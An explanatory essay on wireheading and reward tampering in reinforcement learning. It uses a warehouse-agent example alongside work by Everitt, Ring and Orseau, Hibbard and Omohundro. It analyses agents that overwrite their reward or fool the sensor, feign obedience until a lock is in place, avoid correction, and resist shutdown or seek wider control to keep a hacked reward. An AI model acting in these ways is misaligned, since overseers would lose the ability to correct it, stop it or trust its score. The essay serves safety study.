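# Would an AI that rewrites its own reward stop acting? Wireheading, reward tampering and expected utility

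## The question, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a score. The agent takes an action, receives a number that grades the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Game-playing programs, robots and language models have all learned this way. Wireheading is a failure in which the agent gains control of the number itself, so that its score stays high whether or not it does its task. Writers on AI safety have discussed wireheading for more than twenty years, both as a way a useful machine could become useless and as a way it could become dangerous.

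Newcomers tend to find it obvious that such an AI would become useless. In the forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a self-described "occasional lurker" starts from the stock story of a machine that turns the world into paperclips because each one adds to a counter, then asks, "Why wouldn't a super-intelligent agent simply increment the 'reward' number itself?" That would be faster, easier and surer than making paperclips. The poster therefore expected advanced AI to "brick" itself, running up the counter in a loop and ignoring everything else. Another post, *The Lebowski Theorem*, takes its title from a nickname for the idea that a clever AI would settle for hacking its reward.

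Taking control of its reward may well be the best move available to such an agent. Whether it would then stop acting is a separate question that depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### How the agent chooses

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, have the highest average value. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The tunnel is open nine days in ten, and a delivery through it is worth 1; otherwise the robot gets stuck and the delivery is worth 0. The road over the hill is always open, but the delivery arrives late and is worth 0.8. The tunnel averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the hill averages 0.8, so the robot takes the tunnel. If flooding reduces the tunnel's opening to seven days in ten, its average drops to 0.7 and the robot goes over the hill.

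That sum doesn't include effort. The hill might take four times as much work, but this won't affect the robot's choice unless the designers subtract something for battery use. So the poster's word "easiest" supports the argument less than it seems to. One reader replying to *The Lebowski Theorem* made the same objection, asking whether the argument assumed a lazy AI.

In reinforcement learning, the values come from the reward. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the usual formalism in its chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes". The agent receives a single number, the reward, at each time step, and its goal is to maximize the expected total over the long run. The agent's horizon is how far into the future it counts rewards. Many agents also apply a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step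 it lies in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now and as 0.99 one step later, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Sutton and Barto's chapter also places the computation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This is a modelling convention. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a real installation, what computes the reward is typically "a computer program running on a nearby computer". An agent with enough skill and access could reach that program.

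### A warehouse agent

Imagine an agent that runs the robot arms in a parts warehouse. Each evening a program compares pictures from a camera above the bins with the day's orders, calculates the share of parts that are in the right bins, and writes it as a number between 0 and 1 to a memory register that the agent reads. The number in the register is the reward signal, and the program is the reward function. The planner is the part of the agent that predicts outcomes and chooses actions.

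The agent can sort the parts. Some labels are illegible and the arms drop things, so sorting averages, say, 0.8. The agent can also hang a photograph of perfectly filled bins in front of the camera. The program then runs as its designers wrote it, but outputs 1 because its input is false. Or the agent can gain write access to the register and put a 1 there itself, after which the register's value no longer depends on the camera or the program.

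Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, give a short proof that covers this choice. They assume that the reward lies between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action is available in every situation and always yields 1, and that honest work averages at most some fixed value below 1. With the warehouse's numbers and a discount factor of 0.99, overwriting the register every day is worth 100. Sorting today and overwriting from tomorrow is worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. The gap of 0.2 is the difference between a perfect score and the reward for a day of honest work, and it doesn't depend on the discount factor.

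The proof is sound, but it assumes that the overwrite never fails and that nobody ever takes the register away. In a real warehouse, a technician might notice a perfect score beside a heap of unsorted parts, or the power might fail. The hazard rate is the probability, per step, that the agent loses a reward it has secured, and the proof in effect sets it to zero. The proof also compares overwriting only with sorting, so it does not address what else the agent might do once the register reads 1, such as barring the door to the server room.

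Barring the door would be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for such a goal: the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must in turn increase the reward the agent observes. Barring the door can increase that reward only if the hazard rate is above zero. When it does, even an agent with a perfect score has a reason to bar the door.

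All this assumes that the agent values the number in the register. A reward maximiser does, because it values the future reward signal itself, whatever produces it. A world-state maximiser has a utility function that depends on the state of the world, such as how many parts are in the right bins. It judges every plan, including changes to itself, by its present utility function. Writing a 1 into the register doesn't sort any parts, so a world-state maximiser may well refuse to tamper.

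### The rat and the wire

The word "wireheading" comes from neuroscience by way of science fiction. In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner were implanting electrodes in rats' brains at McGill University, and one electrode missed the sleep-control area they were aiming for. In a 1956 account, reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds described how the rat kept returning to the corner of the box where the experimenter had given it a mild shock. By the next day, he and his colleagues could steer it to almost any spot by giving it small shocks. They starved it for 24 hours, then put food at both ends of a T-shaped platform and delivered the current halfway along one arm. The rat ran to the current and never went on to the food. Olds and Milner published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

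Larry Niven coined the term in his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969). His wireheads have an implant that stimulates the pleasure centre of the brain, and they usually die because they neglect everything else. Yampolskiy's 2014 survey of the machine version of the problem, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, opens with an account of the rats that resembles Niven's story: self-stimulation displaced all interest in sleep, food and water, and the animals died early.

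The laboratory record is more mixed. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a rat that pressed its pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were physically exhausted. Others, with electrodes further forward in the brain, pressed much more slowly when they had the pedal all day instead of for an hour, and Olds interpreted this as genuine satiation.

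People who expect a wireheaded machine to sit still often have this rat in mind, but it is a poor guide, first because it did not sit still. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, after which the rat had to let go and press again. Twenty-six hours at that rate comes to more than 50,000 presses. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of the later research, describes the stimulated rat as strongly energised, the opposite of a depressed patient. The rat stopped pressing only when it tired or the experimenter intervened. When Olds cut the current, it tried the lever about seven times and went to sleep.

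The neglect of food is the more important difference. A rat that wanted as much stimulation as possible over its whole life would have eaten, because it couldn't keep pressing the pedal if it starved. Passing up the mash seems to reflect either a failure of foresight or a current strong enough to drown out hunger. In both cases, the stimulation was acting on the same brain that had to make the choice. Overwriting the warehouse register changes only one number. The agent has no muscles to tire, and if its planner is a separate piece of software that nothing has damaged, it can predict a power cut or a visit from the technician as well as it could before.

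### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

The photograph over the camera and the 1 in the register are both examples of reward tampering, in which the agent changes the process that produces the reward instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. An agent can also collect unearned reward without changing that process. Suppose the program counted correct drops against a daily quota, and the designers forgot that a part can be taken back out of a bin. The agent could then meet the quota by dropping the same bolt into the same bin again and again. It would be exploiting a badly written reward, because the camera, program and register would all be working as intended and the fault would lie in the rule. Similarly, in 2016, a program that OpenAI had trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle through three targets for points instead of finishing the race.

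Papers define these terms differently. Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering excludes what they call the "gaming" of a reward function. Africa and Ting use "reward hacking" for all of these behaviours and treat manipulation of the measurement as a special case, though they stress that the remedies differ. A better rule prevents the trick with the bolt, but no rule helps once the agent can write to the register. The designers then need an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward and cannot gain control of it. Yampolskiy's list of human parallels doesn't separate the two cases. A student who copies an assignment exploits the marking, while one who breaks into the school's computer to change the grade tampers with it.

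Some cases are borderline. In one well-known experiment, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting classify this as reward hacking, but the hand was controlling what the camera could see, much as the photograph does. Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into interference with the reward function and interference with the information that reaches it. The hand seems to fit better in the second category, as a mild case.

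Wireheading, in the sense that matters for whether an agent would stop, is the kind of tampering that gives the agent a high reward whatever happens in the rest of the world. An agent that edited the warehouse program to accept parts in neighbouring bins would be tampering but not wireheading, because its reward would still depend on what the arms did. If the register is stuck at 1, or the camera sees only a photograph, the reward no longer depends on the arms.

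In a small working example, Africa and Ting trained two language models of seven to eight billion parameters on three simple tasks. In one condition, each model graded its own answers, and those grades served as its reward. On one-sentence news summaries, the Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, accuracy reached about 0.20. Because the experimenters gave the model control of its reward, the result shows that training will lead a model to exploit control it already has, but not that a model would gain that control on its own.

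### What counts as stopping

Stopping means choosing to take no further action to influence the world. The planner makes this choice as it makes any other, by comparing expected total rewards. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. At each step it can search for cans, stay where it is and wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. If waiting has the highest expected total, the robot stands still until another option has a higher one. If it searches too long on a low battery, it shuts down, loses 3 points and has to be rescued. The robot is motionless in both cases, but after a shutdown the planner is no longer choosing anything.

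An agent is indifferent between two actions when both have the same expected value. Suppose the warehouse register were certain to read 1 for ever, whatever the agent did. Then doing nothing, sorting parts and pouring concrete around the server room would each score 100. The agent would have no reason to prefer any of them, and its choice would depend on how its software breaks ties. So even if the agent completely succeeded in seizing its reward, the newcomer's argument would establish only indifference. To show that the agent would stop acting, the argument needs a further assumption, such as a cost on action or a rule that breaks ties in favour of doing nothing.

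At least one real program has stopped acting after rewriting its own standards. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko in the late 1970s to make discoveries by modifying its own rules, and he sometimes came in in the morning to find it "dead". In remarks quoted by Yampolskiy, Lenat spoke loosely of suicide, but his more exact account is that Eurisko had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making new discoveries, and it could meet that goal by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Eurisko stopped because its new rules gave inaction full marks. Writing a 1 into the warehouse register does not do this. As long as the planner is running, doing nothing is the best choice only if every other action gives the agent a worse chance of reading a 1 on later days.

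## Which agents would tamper with their reward at all

Only an agent that counts a 1 in the register as success faces the choice between idling and guarding the register. A reward maximiser is such an agent, but a world-state maximiser isn't. The two could run the same warehouse with the same arms, camera and predictions, and differ only in the formula they use to score plans.

### Two ways to score a plan

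A reward maximiser picks the plan with the highest value of

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the number in the register on the first evening, r₂ the number on the second, and so on. The symbol γ is the discount factor, and E marks an expected value. A world-state maximiser picks the plan with the highest value of

E[ u(s₁) + γu(s₂) + γ²u(s₃) + … ]

where s₁ is the state of the world on the first evening and u is the utility function the agent has now, while it is making the plan.

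Let u be the share of parts in the right bins, with the discount factor still at 0.99. Sorting every day averages 0.8, so both formulas give it a value of 80. Now suppose the agent overwrites the register on the first day, the overwrite holds, and the arms stay idle from then on. This plan is worth 100 to the reward maximiser, as before, but 0 to the world-state maximiser, because no part reaches its bin.

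A world-state maximiser could also overwrite the register and go back to sorting the next morning. If the break-in takes a whole day, this plan is worth 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2, slightly less than sorting throughout. If it took no time, the two plans would tie, because the false number neither adds to nor subtracts from a plan's value for this agent. The agent could still have indirect reasons to tamper. If the managers scrap any agent that scores below 0.9, a forged score keeps this one running, and more parts end up in the right bins. A world-state maximiser might well forge the score in that case, but it would carry on sorting afterwards.

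Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare maximising reward with maximising the state of the world through Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, in which you choose whether to enter a machine that would give you the most pleasant delusions but make you useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter the machine, but a world-state maximiser would not.

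### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out what four kinds of agent would do if they could alter their own observations. They based all four on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which has unlimited computing power and considers every environment a computer program could produce. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. The box runs a program on each incoming observation and passes the result to the agent. At first, it passes everything through unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the program the box will run next.

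The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it programs the box to replace the reward with a 1. Only doubt about whether the box exists could stop it. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ its average reward without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P × 1. Not using it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, generously assuming that the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). With the warehouse's average of 0.8, that is about 83%.

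The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when it reaches a goal, and gets more the sooner it reaches it. It will also use the box, because Ring and Orseau define the goal as a pattern in the agent's observations, and the box can produce that pattern directly. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box output something monotonous. The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which values ruling out wrong hypotheses about its environment. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from a signal it wrote itself, so it will not use the box consistently.

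The goal-seeking agent is probably the most instructive of the four, because it shows that an agent can wirehead even without a reward channel. If its goal is to make the camera show full bins, it can achieve that by putting a photograph of full bins in front of the lens.

So far, nothing in Ring and Orseau's world can harm the agent. In the second half of the paper, they place the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They then consider a simplified case in which the agent's program is either intact or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets its own reward to 0. An optimal reward agent with access to the box gets a 1 at exactly those steps where its code is intact. A "survival agent", which values only keeping its original code, gets a 1 at the same steps, so the two behave identically.

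Ring and Orseau expect this to hold more widely, but that is a judgement, and they call their results "statements" supported by "arguments". They are less sure about the goal-seeking agent, which might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also guards its code, but survival alone does not satisfy it, so it must keep investigating the world.

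### Utility that depends on the world

If the problem is that utility is computed from observations, one remedy is to compute it from a model of the environment instead. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer this model from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from it. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are doing in his model of the world. Watching a film on television changes what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

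In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, an agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position of a simulated switch. Once every four steps the switch takes a new position at random, and otherwise it stays where it is. The agent can feed itself false readings. With true readings, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. With false readings, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves its sensor alone. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, which blinds itself, has nearly the same task, except that it has to predict its own next observation rather than the switch's actual position.

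Hibbard acknowledges that he offers examples, not a proof that covers a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that has already learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observations, so it no longer has that reason to keep its sensor accurate. The designers must also describe what they value before the agent has learned its model (his example is "John Smith is healthy") and rely on that description matching something in the model. A short companion note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the model has to be accurate but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

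Daniel Dewey's "value learner", also proposed in 2011, has a set of candidate utility functions instead of a single fixed one. As *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, the agent updates the probability of each candidate from its history of actions and observations. To choose an action, it scores every possible future history with the candidates, weighted by the probabilities they would have if that history came about. This weighting looks like a weak point, because an agent that can shape its own history can also influence which candidate seems right. Everitt and Hutter raise this problem for related methods that learn goals from human behaviour, where the agent may alter its senses so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

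In one proposal, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats its reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. B is the agent's probability that it will observe a given reward in a given state, and C is its probability that the true utility function gives that state the same value. The agent may take an action only if B and C are equal for every possible reward in every state that could follow.

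Suppose the warehouse's scores can take eleven values from 0 to 1, and the agent doesn't yet know which arrangement of parts is best. If it overwrites the register, B assigns a 100% probability to a reading of 1, while C assigns a one-in-eleven probability to a true value of 1. This mismatch rules the action out, so the designers don't have to forbid overwriting explicitly.

For the actions that remain, Everitt and Hutter prove that the observed reward drops out of the value formula, leaving the sum of B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s) over all states s and candidate utility functions u, where a is the action. This is the world-state objective with uncertainty about u. The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as seeing milk in the fridge should change your estimate of whether there is any, though deciding to look shouldn't. The limit on actions provides all the protection, because without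 it the formula gives the same values as plain reward maximisation. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how designers could robustly specify the candidates so that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered.

### Would the agent keep its present goal?

An agent that leaves the register alone might still rewrite its own utility function. No function is easier to satisfy than one that returns 1 for every state of the world, so why wouldn't the agent switch to it?

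*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the standard answer. It argues that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification, and the systems that measure utility from corruption. An agent judges a change of goal by its consequences, and a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the agent's current goals. In Omohundro's later essay, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

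The essay allows for rare exceptions. A system that has become very poor might let a marketer pay to alter its goals, and a defeated military system might accept a partial change to avoid destruction. In both cases the agent still judges the change by its present utility function, and it gives up part of its goal to save the rest, which it could not do by replacing the whole goal with a constant 1.

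Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems and found that it fails for some designs. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command instead of a move would make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Whether it types the command depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on whether it predicts that the edit will change its later choices.

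We can use the warehouse example instead of the chess game. Suppose u is again the share of parts in the right bins, and the agent can replace u with a constant 1 before work starts on the first day. Suppose also that an agent with the edited function would leave the arms idle.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Program assumed to choose later actions | Value of editing | Value of not editing |
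|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at that later time | Makes no difference to the result | 100 | 80 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 80 | 80 |
| Realistic | The present one | The edited one | 0 | 80 |

The hedonistic agent edits its utility function because doing so earns the highest total the formula allows. The ignorant agent does not predict that the edit will change its later actions, so it is indifferent to the edit and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that the edit would leave its arms idle and its bins empty, so it does not make it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that any program a realistic agent switches to will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those the original program would have chosen. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

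Hibbard had already proved a weaker version. He assumed that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent modifies itself only if that is strictly better than staying the same. Under these assumptions, the optimal agent never modifies itself. The later theorem holds no matter how a realistic agent breaks ties between equally good options.

The 2016 proof assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification would do, finds the best plan exactly, and is the only one that can change its program. It also assumes that the agent's observations don't depend on its internal code and that its utility function doesn't reward or punish modification as such. Real machines will probably violate several of these assumptions. An agent that settles for plans close to the best might accept a slightly worse goal at each step, and the losses could compound. Hibbard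 adds that an agent may make a mistake or fail to prevent other agents from corrupting it. So a realistic agent has a reason to preserve its goal but may fail to do so.

The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the register. In the chess example, the agent's original utility function is simply the latest reward it received. A realistic agent would keep that function, but could then alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, because the function assigns maximum utility to reported wins. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point this out in a footnote. A reward maximiser that preserves its goal continues to value reward, just as a parts sorter continues to value sorting parts. An agent can therefore guard its utility function carefully and still wirehead, so Omohundro's argument is compatible with Ring and Orseau's.

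### Tampering with the function and with its inputs

In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues analyse interference with the program and interference with the camera separately, because a design that removes the incentive for one can leave the incentive for the other in place. They use causal influence diagrams, which chart what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other facts about the world, and diamonds for the rewards it maximises. Solid arrows show influence, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an instrumental goal of changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

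In a diagram of the warehouse, one path runs from Monday's action to the contents of the bins and on to the reward. The designers want the agent to earn its reward along this path. If the agent can change the program, another path runs from Monday's action to Tuesday's program and on to Tuesday's reward, bypassing the bins. Without this second path the agent would have no incentive to tamper with the program, but the path doesn't guarantee that it has one. If the program already returned 1 for every picture, for example, the path would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

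One way to remove the incentive to tamper with the reward function is current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. The agent predicts which states a plan would lead to, then scores all of them with its current reward function, so changing that function later would not raise the plan's score. In effect, this turns a reward maximiser into a world-state maximiser whose utility function u is the current reward function.

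Tuesday's program can still matter indirectly, because the agent will use it to choose what to do that day. Everitt and colleagues show the consequences in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares flip the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1.

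An ordinary reward maximiser changes the settings until rocks and diamonds both give a reward of +1, then collects both. An agent that optimises its current reward function, and predicts how a correction would change its later choices, avoids the user and both squares that change the settings, and keeps gathering rocks. This is the "realistic" agent of the 2016 theorem. Its resistance to changing its reward function is a problem here because the function is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering too. A third agent also optimises its current function, but plans as if that function would govern all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

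These results also require the reward function to be private, meaning that nothing in the world responds to it directly. If other parties can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The warehouse agent that forges its score to avoid being scrapped has a similar motive.

Current-reward-function optimisation does not remove the incentive to hang the photograph over the camera. The agent scores its plans by applying today's program to tomorrow's camera images, and that program would give full reward for a picture of full bins. In a second version of the grid, the agent can add up to four fake diamonds to its own view and then walk to the goal area to collect the reward.

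An agent that sees through the same camera as the reward program has a reason not to cover it, because it would no longer see what it was doing. If the warehouse arms have their own sensors, that reason disappears and the incentive to cover the camera is stronger. One remedy, which builds on Hibbard's idea, is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs about the bins instead of the camera's picture. An agent that hung the photograph itself would know that the bins behind it were empty, and would earn nothing for them. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent could gain reward by forming beliefs that the function misinterprets.

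### Which agents the question of stopping concerns

The newcomer's argument fails for a world-state maximiser before the question of stopping arises. Even if the agent tampers with its reward as a means to something else, unsorted parts still lower its utility afterwards. Whether an agent stops after wireheading is therefore mainly a question about agents that value the reward signal and agents whose goals are conditions on their own observations. Whether training produces reward maximisers is a separate, empirical question.

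Whether a reward maximiser can defend itself depends more on its design than on its objective. A note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that such an agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its hardware. But Ring and Orseau place their reward agent in a world that includes its own code, so it has strong reason to protect that code.

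The hedonistic agent is a harder case. A reward maximiser that seizes the register can still lose utility, because the number could fall later. A hedonistic agent that has replaced its utility function with a constant 1 assigns the same value to every state of the world, including those in which a technician shuts it down. Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the worst, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded rewards, and people may find it hard to stop the agent. In a more benign one, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

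## What is still running after the change

Whether an agent stops acting after wireheading depends on which part of it changed. Overwriting the warehouse register leaves the planner intact, but a power surge through the processor may leave nothing that can choose an action. The best-known argument that a wireheaded machine would stop does not distinguish between these cases.

### The Lebowski theorem and the safety valve

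The argument comes from the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who tweeted that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek and treats it as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip-making machine. By this argument, the machine would foresee how much work it takes to turn the universe into paperclips, and would change itself to stop caring about them. The post also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which clever machines either do a task or get out of it, whichever is easier.

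Bach repeated the claim in a talk, *The Ghost in the Machine*. His example was a monk who spends twenty years learning to generate pleasure in his own mind and decides that children are too much work. Evolution selects against such people because they leave no descendants. Bach was less sure what would prevent an AI from generating its own reward. Its designers might secure the reward function cryptographically, but he doubted this would work once the AI "can hold a soldering iron to its own brain".

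The forum post *The Lebowski Theorem* gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the AI being lazy. It claims that for any catastrophic plan, some way of wireheading is quicker and more likely to work, such as bribing a human to change the source code or beaming gamma rays into the memory that holds the counter. Speed and probability both affect expected reward. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a perfect reward that starts tomorrow and never ends is worth 99 today, while one that starts after 500 days of conquest is worth about 0.7. An agent that can do either will hack its reward first, but conquest might still be worthwhile afterwards if it helped the agent keep that reward.

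The same post counts Yampolskiy among the researchers who reject the theorem, but he concluded, more cautiously, that wireheading in self-improving machines above a certain capacity remains an unsolved problem.

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argued from Bach's line that an AI smart enough to hack its reward gains nothing by becoming smarter. He concluded that hackable rewards act as a mild safety valve that stops a dangerous system early. Research that makes AI uninterested in tampering removes this protection. Moderate progress in safety could then be more dangerous than very little, because it would let systems grow far more capable without making their goals safe. Manheim described this last step as his most speculative.

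The idea that reward tampering could act as a safety valve has some support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most reward hacking in the literature so far has been benign. Tampering would also be hard to prevent. The DeepMind post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* says that isolating or encrypting the reward function is unlikely to work indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. But tampering makes people safer only if the agent does nothing harmful afterwards.

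### A seized signal and a working planner

*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, includes a small grid world with a tile that lets an agent alter its own sensors. After the change, every observation carries the largest reward the software allows, about 10¹⁶, so a reinforcement learner's best move is to step on the tile. If nothing in the grid can reverse the change, all the agent's later moves earn the same reward, and it is indifferent between them.

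Suppose the warehouse's technician will notice the unsorted parts, arrive on the eleventh day and permanently set the register to 0. Ten days of perfect reward are worth about 9.6, compared with 100 if nobody resets the register. The planner still works, so it can calculate this difference and will look for ways to keep her out.

The agent may arrange for a lock before it touches the register. If it sorts honestly for five days while doing so, and only then overwrites the register, the plan is worth about 99.0. An agent that expects a visit therefore has a reason to look obedient until it is ready. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an agent with an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop" hacking, and that this could cause further trouble in agents that operate over long periods.

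Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, used the same reasoning against Manheim. An AI that had hacked its reward would want to protect itself and the hacked signal from operators who might shut it down. Dai could see no way to ensure this unless the AI took over the universe and left no other agents except those that shared its aims. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests a smaller but still alarming requirement, that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Both claims are judgements rather than calculations, and how far an agent would go depends on how much each further measure adds to the register's chance of surviving.

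### A reward function that returns a constant

If the reward program runs on a nearby computer, making it return 1 for every picture changes little in this analysis. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. It finds that it can write its own update to replace its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. But the manufacturer can send another update the next day. The agent still has a working planner and a reward it could lose, so it has a reason to block updates.

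The outcome is different when the planner itself uses the edited function to score the future. A participant in the exchange with Wei Dai gave the example of a robot that maximises the number of blue pixels in its camera's view. If it holds a blue screen in front of the camera, it will next try to stop anyone from taking the screen away. If it instead edits its code so that the count is always the same large number, it no longer has a reason to care about the rest of the world. The participant regarded only the edit as true wireheading.

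That seems right for the pixel count, but it leaves out how the planner adds up the days. Say the edited function returns 1. A planner that adds a 1 for every future day, whether or not the machine is running, values all plans at 100, so it has no reason to prevent the technician's visit or to prepare for it before the edit. A planner that adds a 1 only for days on which the machine is running still loses about 90 if she switches it off on the eleventh day. It no longer cares about parts, cameras or registers, but it does care about its power supply and has reason to secure it both before and after the edit. This difference may determine which of the two outcomes Everitt, Filan and colleagues described for the hedonistic agent occurs, indifference to shutdown or a stubborn will to survive.

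The robot might also make the edit by mistake. The participant imagined a robot that doesn't model itself as part of the world. It notices that a number in some running program goes up and down with its reward, and raises that number without realising that the program is its own code. An agent that wireheads by accident would not have prepared for it.

### An overwritten forecast

The same participant asked Wei Dai why the AI would go to the trouble of taking over the universe when it could hack its "expectation operator", the part that calculates expected values, to predict a 100% chance of survival. An agent willing to falsify its reward seems to have no reason not to falsify its forecasts too.

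Wei Dai answered that it is very easy to build an AI that would not do this. The AI only has to use its present expectation calculation when it decides whether to change that calculation. In the warehouse, the agent now forecasts that the technician will come on the eleventh day. Editing the forecast would not keep her away, so the agent expects to collect only 9.6 if it does that, compared with 100 if it uses a lock. The present calculation still favours overwriting the register, because that does change the number the agent will read tomorrow. The agent maximises reward and uses forecasts to find it, so a false forecast would only make it worse at getting reward.

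An agent could still damage its forecasts through a bug or a careless experiment. It would then wrongly predict that every plan ends with the register safely at 1, so it would have no reason to lock the door, and the technician could walk in. The newcomer's picture of a harmless, idle machine is about right in this case, but the agent reaches that state by accident, since a planner that foresaw the damage would have avoided it.

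Some agents might find beliefs rewarding in themselves. Tomasik (2014) describes an animal that feels relief when it believes it is safe from predators, even though its senses register no change. Such an animal can fake its reward by changing what it believes. People occasionally do this on purpose, for example by joining a cult because they expect its members to persuade them. They can't change their beliefs by willpower, because the brain has no wiring from its control centres to the connections that store beliefs. A program that can write to its own memory might not have that protection.

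Tomasik thinks the outcome depends on whether the agent judges such a change by its current utility function and beliefs or by those it would have afterwards. The same difference separates the realistic agent from the hedonistic one. Tomasik calls the argument speculative, and says he has heard of real AIs that wireheaded themselves.

Even an agent that gets reward for feeling safe has some reason to prepare, though, because a false belief that it is safe produces reward only while the machine holding that belief is running. As long as its forecasts are accurate, the agent can predict that it will get ten days of high reward if it leaves the door open and many more days if it locks the door. It would do best to lock the door before deceiving itself.

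### A destroyed planner

The remaining possibility is that the agent destroys the part of itself that chooses actions. Donald Hobson, who also replied to Manheim, imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the current in one of its own wires, because current in that wire had reliably accompanied reward during training. The AI could increase the current by applying a high voltage to itself, which would burn out its circuits.

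How attractive the surge is depends on how much the agent values future reward. Suppose the surge gives a single reward of 50, and the ordinary current gives 1 a day for as long as the machine lasts. With no risk of interruption, the ordinary current is worth more in total if the daily discount factor is above 0.98. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore take the surge and be destroyed, while one with 0.99 would keep the ordinary current. Hobson thought the AI's best long-term plan was to take over the universe, store all the energy and feed it slowly into the wire. The AI might also disable itself permanently if it gained access to its own internals before it understood what it was, but he thought few of the possible designs and laboratory set-ups would lead to either kind of burnout.

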